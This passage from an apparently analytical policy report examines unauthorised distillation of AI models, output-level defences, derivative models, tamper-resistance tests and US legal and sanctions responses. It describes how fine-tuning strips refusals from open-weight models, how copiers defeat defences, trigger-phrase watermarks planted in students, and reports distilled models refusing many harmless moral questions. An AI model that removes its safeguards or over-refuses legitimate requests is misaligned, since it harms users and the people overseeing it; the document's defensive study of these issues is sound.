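If the damaged copy finds a token more likely than the normal copy does, Δ is positive. Training a model on a token makes that token more likely, so training on one with a positive Δ tends to push the weights in the harmful direction. The teacher picks its next token with a probability proportional to:

exp(log p(token; teacher) / τ + λΔ)

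Here τ is the temperature and λ sets the strength of the defence. At λ = 0 the teacher samples normally. Suppose τ is 1, the teacher gives "so" a probability of 70%, "thus" 29% and "banana" 1%, and λΔ is 0 for "so" and 1 for the other two. The probabilities become 46%, 52% and 2%. The teacher is now slightly more likely to write "thus" than "so", but still almost never writes "banana". Each token requires two extra calculations with the small proxy model.

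Savani and colleagues tested this with the same 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek teacher, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen proxy and a 3-billion-parameter Llama student. On mathematics problems, the teacher could stay 70% accurate while producing traces that made the student worse when it trained on them. Raising the temperature, which makes the teacher's output more random, had the same effect only once the teacher's accuracy had fallen to 20%.

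An accuracy of 70% is still a large drop. Ma and colleagues measured this teacher at 88.8% on GSM8K without a defence, so customers would get about 30 wrong answers in every 100 instead of 11. They also found a lot of repetition in the text from antidistillation sampling, and the AI judge in their test scored it 2.31 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with 4.12 for the originals. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) therefore argues that tests should check the fluency and usability of the traces as well as the accuracy of the answers.

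Reinforcement learning also seems to weaken this defence. Javaheri and colleagues tested the defence at three strengths, which lowered the teacher's score by 10%, 30% and 86% of its normal value. After reinforcement learning, students trained on the two milder versions did almost as well as one trained on normal traces. Only the strongest version did lasting harm, and it made the teacher too weak to sell. However, even a defence that removed all the benefit of the traces would have lowered the student's final score by only about one point, because the student, with half a billion parameters, scored 40.3% after reinforcement learning alone and 41.6% when it had first learned from normal traces.

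### Paraphrasing, truncating and planting errors

*DistillGuard* tested simpler changes that a provider can make to a finished response. For paraphrasing, a second model rewords the response, with an instruction that sets how freely to reword it. For truncation, software cuts the response off after a fixed number of tokens. To plant errors, the provider asks the teacher model for convincing solutions that reach the wrong answer on a random share of the prompts.

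The teacher was again the larger of two Qwen models, and the student was the smaller. The copier had 10,000 prompts covering mathematics, programming and general instructions. It sent each prompt to the teacher once and trained the student on every response without checking it.

| Defence | Student, mathematics | Student, programming | Student, conversation (out of 10) | Teacher's relative loss, mathematics |
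|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | – |
| Light paraphrasing | 66.0% | 92.7% | 8.08 | About 0% |
| Heavy paraphrasing | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 7.9% |
| Cut off at 1,024 tokens | 67.4% | 89.0% | 8.11 | 4.1% |
| Cut off at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | 13.0% |
| Errors in 5% of answers | 66.6% | 91.5% | 7.84 | 3.8% |
| Errors in 30% of answers | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 23.5% |

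Paraphrasing did not protect the teacher, since an accurate rewording contains the same solution. It also broke some of the teacher's code, which lowered its programming score for customers by 9% to 12%. Even when 30% of the answers were wrong, the student hardly got worse at mathematics and did slightly better at programming, while the teacher's mathematical accuracy for customers fell by almost a quarter. *DistillGuard* concludes that output-level defences are generally insufficient. A copier that checked its data could presumably do better still.

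The conclusion is probably right, but this experiment is weaker evidence for it than the table suggests, because the main results leave out the student's score before training. The student was already a capable chatbot, and if it scored nearly as well before training on the teacher's answers, there was little improvement for a defence to prevent.

### What counts as breaking a defence

*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai et al., 2026) argues that a defence's effectiveness depends on what the copier can do, so every test should specify a query budget (the total number of requests), a data budget (the number of different prompts) and an interface (what the API lets customers send and what it returns). Earlier tests mostly assumed a copier that sends each prompt once and trains on the text it gets back.

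A retest of antidistillation sampling used the original models and 5,231 GSM8K problems, at five strengths that left the teacher at least 70% accurate. Deleting repeated passages before training, which requires no extra requests, raised the student above its score without distillation. The earlier finding that training on the traces could make a student worse therefore depended on the copier not cleaning the data.

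Next, they gave the copier more requests for the same problems, so it could ask again when an answer was wrong. With twice as many requests as problems, the defence had almost no effect at its three lowest strengths. Honest customers would ask again too, so the more a defence spoils the answers, the more repeat requests a provider has to allow everyone. If each attempt has a 70% chance of being right, a customer needs 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.4, attempts on average. When Libon and colleagues allowed the copier as many attempts as an honest customer would need, it recovered nearly all the lost accuracy at the higher strengths.

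Some APIs let customers write the beginning of the model's reply, and supplying a single word this way raised the student's score by about five more points. When this was combined with a larger query budget, the defence had almost no effect at any of the five strengths. Anthropic removed this feature starting with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and many providers have stopped returning token probabilities. These API decisions may matter more than the choice of sampling method.

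These results cover one defence and one set of school-level problems. The problems had known answers, so the copier could tell when to ask again. A copier collecting legal memos has no such easy check. A provider should still be wary of any published result that assumes a careless copier. Libon and colleagues note that *The Distillation Game* also found defences much less effective against a copier that gave more weight to the most useful traces.

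### Different ways of copying

A defence may also work against one method of training a student but not another. In October, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested three defences against three kinds of copying in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* The first kind fine-tuned the student on the teacher's answers. The second started from a few questions and generated follow-ups. The third trained the student to prefer the teacher's answers to the student's own. The defences were antidistillation sampling, trace rewriting and DOGe, which retrains the teacher's final layer to make its outputs poor training data.

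The teacher was a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, and the student was one with 7 billion. Each copier could make 1,000 requests. The table gives the student's average score on six tests of science, general knowledge, common sense, truthfulness and mathematics.

| Way of copying | No defence | Antidistillation sampling | DOGe | Trace rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on answers | 57.6% | 56.8% | 56.6% | 57.3% |
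| Generating follow-up questions | 63.3% | 59.8% | 63.8% | 62.6% |
| Learning to prefer the teacher's answers | 57.7% | 58.3% | 57.5% | 57.1% |

The largest drop was 3.5 points, and two of the nine combinations slightly helped the copier. Trace rewriting had cut one student's score by 61.3 points in the earlier test, but here it cut no score by more than 0.8 points.

The test conditions explain part of the difference. Four-fifths of the questions in the benchmark's shared pool came from ordinary chatbot conversations, which rarely need long mathematical solutions. A student model trained on only 1,000 answers may also have learned little for a defence to remove. The copiers did not rewrite the altered answers before training, because Liu and colleagues tested such rewriting only against hidden marks that show where text came from. The benchmark does not show that trace rewriting fails on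 long mathematical solutions, but a provider that serves all kinds of customers can't assume that a defence proven on school mathematics will protect its model's other abilities.

Javaheri and colleagues think refusing requests in particular subjects is more sensible, as Fable 5's filters do with hacking. This protects only the chosen subjects, but a refusal gives the student model no solution to imitate, and customers who ask about other subjects are unaffected.

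### Secretly altering answers for suspected copiers

A provider can avoid degrading answers for most customers by altering only those it sends to users it suspects of copying its model. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommended this in September, asking AI companies to change such answers subtly to make distillation less effective. Hsiao (2026), in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers to suspected Chinese*, reports that the recommendation covers requests that a provider is highly confident are malicious, and that the provider would not tell the user about the change.

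The provider's detection system would estimate how likely each account is to be copying the model. Software would send requests from accounts above some threshold through one of the defences described above, while other accounts would get normal answers. Providers have already made some hidden changes. According to Libon and colleagues, leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, showed that the API silently added descriptions of made-up tools to the model's instructions in some sessions. They count this as a defence against distillation.

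Unlike a ban, a secret change to a model's outputs doesn't alert the copier, so the copier may spend weeks training on slightly worse data. The copier may also start to distrust the data it already has and spend money checking it.

But the agencies' own advisory says that Chinese companies use sophisticated quality checks to detect countermeasures. Suppose a copier includes 100 questions with known answers, and the model normally gets five of them wrong. If the provider spoils 30% of the answers, the copier will see about 33 errors and know that something has changed. If the provider spoils only 1%, the copier will see about six and probably notice nothing. But planted errors subtle enough to escape notice are likely to have little effect on training. In *DistillGuard*'s test, even errors in 30% of the answers did little harm to the student's mathematics and programming. Rewriting the model's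 reasoning might do more damage without making the answers wrong, but a copier can notice a sudden change in style.

The more serious objection is that the provider will sometimes be wrong about who is copying. In the earlier example, 999 honest accounts were still under suspicion after two independent tests. If each made 100 requests a day and the provider spoiled 5% of the answers, honest customers would receive about 5,000 bad answers a day. A customer who is wrongly banned will complain, but one who gets a slightly wrong drug dose or faulty code may never learn why the answer was wrong. The provider would then have no complaints from which to estimate how often it makes this mistake.

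Planting errors in a model's answers can harm innocent people even when the provider has correctly identified a copier. The errors would also reach a reseller's ordinary customers, and would have reached the Moonshot users whose questions went to Claude. If a copier is using a stolen API key, the key's rightful owner would get altered answers too. Faulty code could end up in software used by people with no connection to either company.

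The agencies' recommendation is reasonable if altering a response means revealing less. When several independent signals link an account to a copying campaign, a provider could leave out the reasoning, shorten its summaries or answer with an older model. A customer flagged by mistake would then get worse service, but no deliberate falsehoods. The provider could say in its terms that suspicious accounts may receive less detail, which would inform all customers without alerting a particular copier.

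Planting errors is much harder to justify, because it puts honest people at risk and published evidence suggests it barely slows someone copying the model. Any provider that alters answers should log each change and have a person review the account within a few days. If the customer turns out to be honest, the provider can then tell them which answers it altered.

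## Dealing with derivative models

Altering a model's outputs no longer helps once someone has trained another model on them. The new model usually lacks the original's safeguards, and its owner can retrain it, publish it or use it to train other models. Limiting the spread of capabilities then depends on what derivative models can do, whether anyone can prove where they came from, and who is responsible for them.

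### Kinds of derivative

Many derivatives come from the original developer. Google's Flash models are smaller versions of larger Gemini models. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the company made Kimi K3.1 Pro by giving K3 much more reinforcement learning. Outsiders can fine-tune open-weight models or merge them. Merging combines the weights of several models of the same design, for example by averaging them, and needs no further training. Outsiders can also make derivatives of closed models through unauthorised distillation, which means training a student model on the closed model's outputs without permission.

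| Derivative | What it takes from the original | What the original developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own version | Weights, outputs or both | Change or withdraw it, unless its weights are public |
| Fine-tuned or merged open-weight model | Weights | Enforce the licence; ask hosting sites to remove copies |
| Student distilled without permission | Outputs | Stop further collection, but not use of the student |

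Some models are derived from more than one earlier model. For example, DeepSeek trained several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on outputs from its R1 model, so a fault in one of the resulting models could come from Qwen2.5, R1 or the new training.

### From Claude to Kimi and beyond

Moonshot's models illustrate how a capability could pass from a closed model to companies that never used it:

1. Moonshot collected Claude's answers and extracted reasoning traces from some of them, according to Anthropic. Anthropic could ban the accounts, but it lost control of the answers as soon as it sent them.
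2. Moonshot used this material to train its Kimi models. Only Moonshot could now monitor their users or withdraw them.
3. Moonshot published Kimi weights and gave up that control as well.
4. Other companies built on Kimi. Cursor, an American coding start-up, used it to help build its agent Composer 2, and Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model, as Fortune (2026) reported.

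The connection between the second and fourth steps is uncertain because Anthropic does not say which versions of Kimi were trained on Claude's answers, or how much this improved them. It is more specific about Alibaba, naming Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. But a company can take part in the fourth step without knowing about the first. It can download Kimi, follow its licence and still end up with abilities that came from Claude.

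### Why safeguards get left behind

Much of a closed model's protection consists of filters and account checks that run on the provider's computers, so a student model trained on the closed model's answers lacks that protection. The developer of an open-weight model can publish filters alongside the weights, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone running the model can easily switch them off.

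Refusals are part of the model itself, but a student model learns them only if they appear in its training data. Someone collecting solutions to programming problems will see few refusals and has little reason to keep them. Fine-tuning can also remove refusals that a model has already learned and leave the underlying abilities in place. This is because refusal training is itself a form of fine-tuning, and research quoted in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) suggests that fine-tuning usually adds only a thin "wrapper" over abilities from earlier training.

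Most tests of distilled models find that they are less safe. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen et al., 2026) compared 32 open models on about 22,000 harmful prompts. The models DeepSeek distilled from R1 were consistently less safe than the models they started from, and were among the three most vulnerable families.

Distillation can improve some behaviors while worsening others. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), distilled models leaked private information in 50% of cases under one kind of attack, compared with 97% for ordinary instruction-tuned models. But they refused 32% of harmless moral questions, compared with 0.5% for the ordinary models. A developer therefore has to test a student model separately, even if its teacher is safe.

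Copying refusals on purpose can fail too. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes an attempt to pass a teacher model's safe behaviour to three small models. All three became easier to jailbreak. Keeping only simple refusals in the training data made two of the three safer than before, but they still lost some of their ability to solve mathematics problems.

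### Dangerous skills from harmless conversations

Anthropic found that distillation can pass on biological or hacking ability even when the collected exchanges contain little about either, which makes the loss of safeguards more serious. Anthropic says this happens because reasoning ability affects performance on nearly every task. For instance, a student model that learns from Claude how to debug ordinary software may also get better at finding security flaws.

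Anthropic gave no figures for this experiment, so the size of the effect is unknown. Judging by Kimi K3's results, the effect may have limits. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5, according to the US standards agency NIST. The technology site The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain why K3 lagged. General abilities may have been easier to copy than hacking skills, particularly since Fable's filters blocked much of the relevant material.

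K3.1 Pro did much better three months later. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot found that the model's hacking ability rose steadily with additional training, and traced the increase to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. A student that starts out weak at hacking may therefore improve quickly.

### How easily fine-tuning removes refusals

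*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters against nine kinds of tampering. It scored harmful answers from 0 to 1, with higher scores for answers that complied fully, specifically and convincingly. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test, because a model that complies with harmful requests is less dangerous if it has lost the knowledge needed to answer them well.

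Every model failed against at least one attack, with a worst-case score above 0.74. Ordinary models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. Larger size did not help, as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters reached 0.93 after training on fewer than a hundred examples. Some models had little protection to begin with, such as a Mistral model that scored 0.64 before any tampering.

Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened the safeguards, though by much less. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters averaged 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after malicious tampering. A hospital that adapts a model to its own records could unintentionally make it less safe, and should repeat the safety tests afterwards.

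### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A developer can try to keep a model from learning dangerous material, so that there is less for tampering to uncover. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Their software first searched each training document for listed terms, such as "pathogen". In one version, a small classifier then checked some of the documents containing two or more of these terms and selected which to remove. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more terms, about 8% of the total.

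The filtered models did much worse on biology questions used as a proxy for weapons knowledge, but no worse in unrelated subjects. They also withstood 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology text, whereas safeguards added after pre-training generally fail within several hundred steps. Harmless fine-tuning did not restore the missing knowledge.

However, the filtered models made good use of a passage containing the answer when the researchers put it in the prompt. Adding circuit-breaking, a training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful subjects, prevented this. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. O'Brien and colleagues reply that anyone able to find the passage could simply read it. That is reassuring when the attacker needs a single fact, but less so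 when a stronger model can use many papers to produce a plan.

The test is also better evidence about hobbyists than about states. Each fine-tuning attack ran for about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost around $100 at an assumed $3 per chip-hour. A determined group could spend far more.

Results elsewhere are mixed. According to Casper and colleagues, filtering seems to work for whole fields of science but not for narrow scientific topics or general tendencies such as rudeness. They list its effect on hacking as an open question because hacking is closely tied to ordinary programming. One version of filtering had no useful effect on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss.

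### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot has since provided some evidence on hacking. Before releasing K3.1 Pro, it removed security-related data from both the general training material and the reinforcement learning, and kept ordinary programming tasks. It then tested whether the model could write working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with three attempts at each. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

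| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, another open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

Removing the data reduced K3.1 Pro's gain over K3 from 57.2 percentage points to 47.7, or by about a sixth. The number of failed tasks doubled, but the released model still solved four out of five. It also matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests, so the removal did not make it a weak attacker.

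Moonshot aimed only to avoid extending the most advanced hacking ability available anywhere. It says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. On Moonshot's own test, the removal also moved K3.1 Pro from ahead of DeepSeek's open model to behind it. Moonshot also argues that open access helps defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review.

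By that standard the removal had some value, but it gave defenders little extra time. The outcome shows that filtering hacking data is much less effective than O'Brien and colleagues' results for biology might suggest. The comparison is imperfect because Moonshot started from K3, which already had some hacking ability, and removed data only from later training. Maier sensibly suggests that other developers publish the same comparison of training with and without the data.

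### Training that resists tampering

Some methods try to make refusals harder to remove. During training, the developer may simulate an attacker's fine-tuning and adjust the weights so that the attack does less damage. Hossain and colleagues tested seven such defences, and none withstood full-strength attacks while keeping the model useful. On two of the models tested, four defences left the average harm score within 0.04 of an undefended model's.

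TAR, one of the better-known methods, lowered a Llama model's worst-case score by 0.12. But the model's score on the general knowledge test also fell from about 45% to 18%, a loss few customers would accept. Part of that drop occurred because the model stopped following the required answer format.

Defences did better against a weak attack that used little training and only 2% harmful data. On one Qwen model, a defence called Booster cut the harm score from 0.56 to 0.07. Such defences might help with accidental damage, or when a provider screens most harmful examples out of a customer's fine-tuning data, but they do almost nothing against someone who has the weights and a couple of days to retrain the model. Buyers also have reason to doubt developers' own tests. Casper and colleagues found that developers often reported that their defences survived thousands of training steps, but even the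 best survived only several hundred when other researchers attacked them.

### Licences and hosting sites

A licence can forbid harmful uses, require anyone who publishes a derivative to keep the same terms, or limit commercial use. Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights under a restrictive licence, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. Such terms can influence a company with customers and lawyers, but a criminal group will ignore them. They also do little to restrict a student model trained on the original model's outputs unless the developer can show that it was trained on them.

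Hosting sites are a better place to act because most people get open-weight models from a few of them. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Modified image models have become the most common tool for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

A model-hosting site could require each uploader to name the parent model and describe the changes. It could also run a standard safety test on popular uploads, remove models advertised for crime, and block exact copies from being uploaded again. Researchers who need unsafe models could apply for access. These rules would not recover copies already downloaded, and uploaders could move to a site with looser rules. But they would make harmful versions harder for casual users to find, with little inconvenience to everyone else.

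### Testing where a model came from

For a fine-tuned or merged model, comparing weights usually gives the best evidence. Training starts from random numbers, so corresponding weights in two independently trained models should be almost unrelated. Fine-tuning normally changes weights only slightly, so a derivative's weights remain very close to its parent's. With a million pairs of unrelated weights, a typical chance correlation is about 1 ÷ √1,000,000, or 0.001, so a correlation of 0.9 could not be an accident. Someone hiding a model's origin can reorder its internal parts without changing its answers, so the tester has to match the two models' parts before comparing their weights.

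This method does not work for distilled student models, which usually have different designs and starting weights. It also requires access to the suspect model's weights, which a closed developer will rarely give without a court order.

A provider can instead watermark its answers in a way that carries over to models trained on them. Ma and colleagues used a model to rewrite 10% of the teacher's reasoning traces, adding a secret association between a trigger and a target phrase. A student trained on the traces learned the association. To test a suspect model, the provider includes the trigger in its questions and checks for the target. The table gives results across three small students, using 20 questions per test.

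| Watermark | Tests that identified a distilled student | Tests that wrongly flagged a clean model |
|---|---|---|
| Secret association, added by rewriting | 99–100% | 0–2% |
| Secret message, inserted directly | 52–100% | 0–2% |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 100% | 99–100% |
| Favouring certain tokens | 0–88% | 0–1% |
| Hidden signal in token probabilities | 4–8% | 7–16% |

The synonym method's seemingly excellent results are misleading because it also flagged nearly every clean model as a copy. The rewriting method still worked well after the copier paraphrased or filtered the traces, and doing so made the student model worse at mathematics.

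The evidence for the test's low false-alarm rate is limited. Ma and colleagues ran 100 tests for each rate, and even zero false alarms in 100 tests is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. They also used only three clean models, all with 8 billion parameters or fewer. A 2% false-alarm rate would matter if a regulator screened widely. Among 1,000 models of which ten were copies, the regulator would find all ten but also wrongly accuse about 20 developers. The experiment also did not cover reinforcement learning or a second student trained on the first. A provider would need the test to work on such second students to follow a long chain of derivative models.

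Behavioural fingerprinting needs no advance preparation. A tester asks the suspect model and its supposed teacher the same unusual questions and compares their mistakes, favourite phrases and refusals. The result means little unless the tester also questions unrelated models. Suppose the suspect gives the same wrong answer as Claude to 60% of trick questions. That is suspicious if unrelated models of the same age do so 20% of the time, but not if they do so 55% of the time. The false-alarm rate depends on which models the tester chooses for comparison, so a report that doesn't name them is hard to trust.

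Even a convincing resemblance does not prove unauthorised copying. People post chatbots' answers on websites, in code and in public datasets, so a developer that collects web text will train on other companies' outputs without querying their models. This can even lead a model to identify itself by another model's name. Two models may also resemble each other because both were trained on outputs from the same third model. If Kimi had some of Claude's habits, a model trained in good faith on Kimi's outputs could pick them up without its developer ever querying Claude.

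Watermarks have the same weakness if customers publish the marked text. A provider could reduce it by giving suspicious accounts their own marks, so that a match would point to particular accounts instead of the web. The strongest evidence would combine such a match with records linking those accounts to the developer and dates showing that the text was collected before the training. Resemblance alone is a good reason to investigate, but it is not enough to justify a penalty.

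### Who should answer for a derivative

Casper and colleagues note that open-weight models are often modified many times in several countries, which makes it hard to decide who is accountable for harm. A reasonable approach is to hold each party responsible for harm it could have foreseen and prevented.

The original developer can remove its model's refusals and test it in that state before release. Every model in *TamperBench* lost its safeguards, so a developer that publishes weights should assume its model will too, and judge the release on that basis. The developer should not be responsible for a dangerous skill that someone else added with large amounts of new data. Whoever modifies a model should be responsible for the skills they add and the safeguards they remove. A hosting site cannot inspect every upload closely, but it can act on clear warnings and should be responsible if it ignores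 them.

Under the EU AI Act, a modifier's duties depend mainly on how much computing the modification used. European Commission guidelines from July 2025 treat a modifier as the provider of a general-purpose model if the modification used more than a third of the computing that trained the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate how much computing trained the original, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for an original with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most powerful models, and a third of 10²³ for others. For a model without systemic risk, the new provider's duties, such as documenting training data, apply only to the modification.

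The EU threshold exempts the many companies and researchers who make small, harmless changes, but it misses the changes that matter most for safety. The hostile fine-tuning in *Deep Ignorance* used about 300 million tokens on models trained on 550 billion. That is less than 0.06% of the original training, or about one six-hundredth of the EU threshold, and removing refusals takes far less. The Commission calls its figure indicative, which leaves some room for judgement. It would be better to add a test based on what the modification does. Anyone who publishes a version with its safeguards removed would then have to disclose this and answer for foreseeable harm, however little computing the modification took.

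The one-third rule fits distilled student models poorly, since their weights do not come from the teacher. A company that trains its own base model and then fine-tunes it on Claude's answers is the provider of a new model, with its own duties under the Act. Anthropic should not be liable for that model's missing safeguards, because it neither made the model nor agreed to the copying. But if the company starts from someone else's open-weight model, as DeepSeek did with Qwen2.5, the threshold depends on the compute used to train that base model, and the teacher's compute is not counted.

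## Using law, sanctions and export controls

A developer that can prove who copied its model still needs a way to make the copier stop or pay. Lawmakers wrote most of the relevant laws to cover stolen files, hacked computers or shipped goods, so courts and officials have to work out how those laws apply to someone who copies a model by opening an account and asking it questions.

### Contract terms

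According to *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* (Tishler, 2026), OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using its outputs to build "imitation frontier AI models", and Anthropic's terms are similar. If a customer breaks these terms, the provider can close the account and sue for its losses. These measures can deter an identifiable company with assets within a court's reach, but not someone running 5,000 accounts under false names.

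The terms also bind only people who accept them. A company that buys recorded conversations from a data vendor, as Anthropic says SenseTime did, may never have agreed to them.

### Trade secrets and reverse engineering

US law protects information as a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and it is valuable because others don't know it. Model weights and unpublished training methods easily qualify. A model's answers are a harder case, because the provider sells them to anyone who pays.

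The law also allows reverse engineering. A company may buy a rival's engine, take it apart and build a competing one. A copier could argue that it did the same with a model. The provider would reply that it sold only limited access to the model, on terms that prohibited copying. Tishler considers it an open question whether breaking those terms turns lawful reverse engineering into misappropriation, and no published decision directly addresses it.

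The closest precedent is *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), in which the defendants used a bot to collect more than 43 million insurance quotes from a public website in four days. A federal appeals court held that this could be improper even though anyone could look up a single quote, because no human could have gathered so many. The scale is roughly comparable to that of Alibaba's accounts, since the bot collected about 11 million quotes a day and the accounts reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day. But collecting enough quotes reproduces the database they came from, while collecting a model's answers does not reproduce its weights. To apply the precedent, a court would have to accept that the model's abilities are themselves the trade secret.

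It is also hard to prove what a company did with a model's answers, because the evidence is on the company's own computers. An accused company can say that it used the answers only to test its own model, which involves much the same queries as collecting training data.

Trade-secret law can also apply to someone who acquires a secret from a thief, if that person knew or had reason to know of the theft. A start-up that builds on an open-weight model may therefore have to ask where the model's abilities came from. A start-up that began using Kimi after Anthropic's public accusations would find it harder to claim it didn't know than one that began earlier.

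### Fraud and computer misuse

Prosecutors may find it easier to charge people who copy a model for deception than for the copying itself. CNAS thinks that using false credentials may be wire fraud and may also violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. Selling such credentials can also be a crime. But these laws probably would not cover a company that opened an account in its own name, paid its bills and then trained on the model's answers. Contract law would normally apply instead.

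Enforcement is difficult because the people involved are often abroad. In December 2024 Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen access to OpenAI models on Microsoft's cloud. Customers used the service to make deepfake images of people without their consent. The named defendants were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and Britain. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* says criminal charges against people in China would be difficult to enforce for the same reason, and therefore recommends starting with national security powers.

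### The Entity List

The Entity List names foreign organisations that need a US licence to receive American goods, software or technology covered by export rules. To add a company, officials need only reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that its activities threaten US national security or foreign policy. They don't have to show that distillation is illegal. A Just Security article argues that the public evidence against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax already meets this standard.

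However, listing a company does not necessarily cut it off from American models. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the list, does not regard providing cloud computing or answering API requests as supplying a controlled item, according to CNAS. An American provider might therefore be free to keep answering a listed company's prompts.

Zhipu's case suggests that the Entity List has little effect on copying. BIS listed the company in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military. Seventeen months later, Zhipu began the campaign against Claude described earlier. Anthropic already refused to serve China, so Zhipu was using accounts it wasn't supposed to have, and the additional prohibition did not stop it.

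Listing mainly makes it harder for a company to get chips, and Chinese technology companies have responded by setting up new, unlisted subsidiaries within weeks. BIS wrote a rule that would automatically cover any company at least half owned by listed companies, but the government suspended it until November 2026 as part of a trade truce with China.

### Financial sanctions

Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the president can declare a national emergency, freeze a foreign company's American assets and forbid Americans to deal with it. These blocking sanctions automatically extend to any company at least half owned by the target, which makes them harder to evade by creating a new subsidiary. The president could also impose a narrower ban on supplying AI services to named developers, which would close the gap in the Entity List.

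CNAS and Just Security would both increase the pressure in steps, but they would start with different targets. CNAS would first block the resellers and bar American companies from providing AI services to the Chinese developers. Just Security would first put the three developers on the Entity List, then stop American cloud companies from renting them computing power for training, and block resellers and the individual executives and engineers involved. Both would block the developers themselves only if the copying continued. The pressure rises gradually because a threat works only while the government can still do something worse and the company knows how to avoid it.

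Sanctions would hurt a company with foreign customers, investors and bank accounts much more than one that does nearly all its business in China. They would also affect American businesses, which would have to stop paying for a blocked company's models. Sanctions can't recall weights a developer has already published.

### What Washington did in 2026

On 23 April the White House issued National Security and Technology Memorandum 4 (NSTM-4), the memo from Michael Kratsios mentioned earlier. In it, the White House promised to share information with American AI companies and to look for ways to hold copiers accountable, but the memo imposed no penalties.

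Kratsios made a more specific accusation on 22 July, claiming that Moonshot had used an internal platform to distil Anthropic's Fable and had obtained banned Nvidia servers in Thailand (Quartz, 2026). Schwartz reported in *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies’ Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations* that BIS was investigating Chinese companies' access to chips and that officials had held preliminary talks about listing Moonshot. By mid-October the government had not listed any open-weight developer over distillation (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*).

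Two bills in Congress would require the government to identify foreign copiers and resellers within 180 days and to publish a list of the copiers. They are the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 8283, and the U.S. Senate's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (2026), known as the BLADE Act or S. 5252. The bills differ mainly in how much choice they leave to officials.

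| | H.R. 8283, as introduced | S. 5252 |
|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Huizenga and Moolenaar | Hagerty and Kim |
| Entity List | A committee of agencies votes on each company | BIS must add every company identified |
| Copying before the first assessment | Does not count towards listing | Counts |
| Blocking sanctions | The president may impose them | The president must impose them, but can grant waivers |
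| Latest step found | House committee approved an amended version in April | Referred to the Senate Banking Committee on 5 August |

The House committee voted 43 to 0 for the bill, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). In mid-November, Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) was still urging Congress to pass it. If the bill has not become law when this Congress ends in early January, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

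The BLADE Act, a Senate bill, would require export controls and sanctions unless the president certifies to Congress that a waiver is in the national interest. The press release from Senator Bill Hagerty's office, *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act* (2026), says only that the bill would "authorize" them. Making these measures mandatory makes the threat more credible, but it also makes it harder to take a gradual approach like those proposed by CNAS and Just Security.

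Neither bill would work quickly, because both allow 210 days (about seven months) for the first decisions on listing. Sacks estimates that the entire American lead over China is roughly that long.

Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) objects that the House bill defines copying too broadly, because it relies heavily on companies' terms of service. The objection applies to the Senate bill too. Under either bill, training on a model's answers in breach of its owner's terms counts as a "model extraction attack", even without fake accounts. Neither bill sets a minimum size, and both cover any foreign person, wherever they live. A Canadian start-up that fine-tuned a small model on a few thousand ChatGPT answers could meet the definition. Under the Senate bill, officials who identified the start-up would have to list and sanction it unless the president stepped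 in. CNAS's definition avoids this by requiring copying "at scale" for a foreign adversary, and Congress could add a similar limit.

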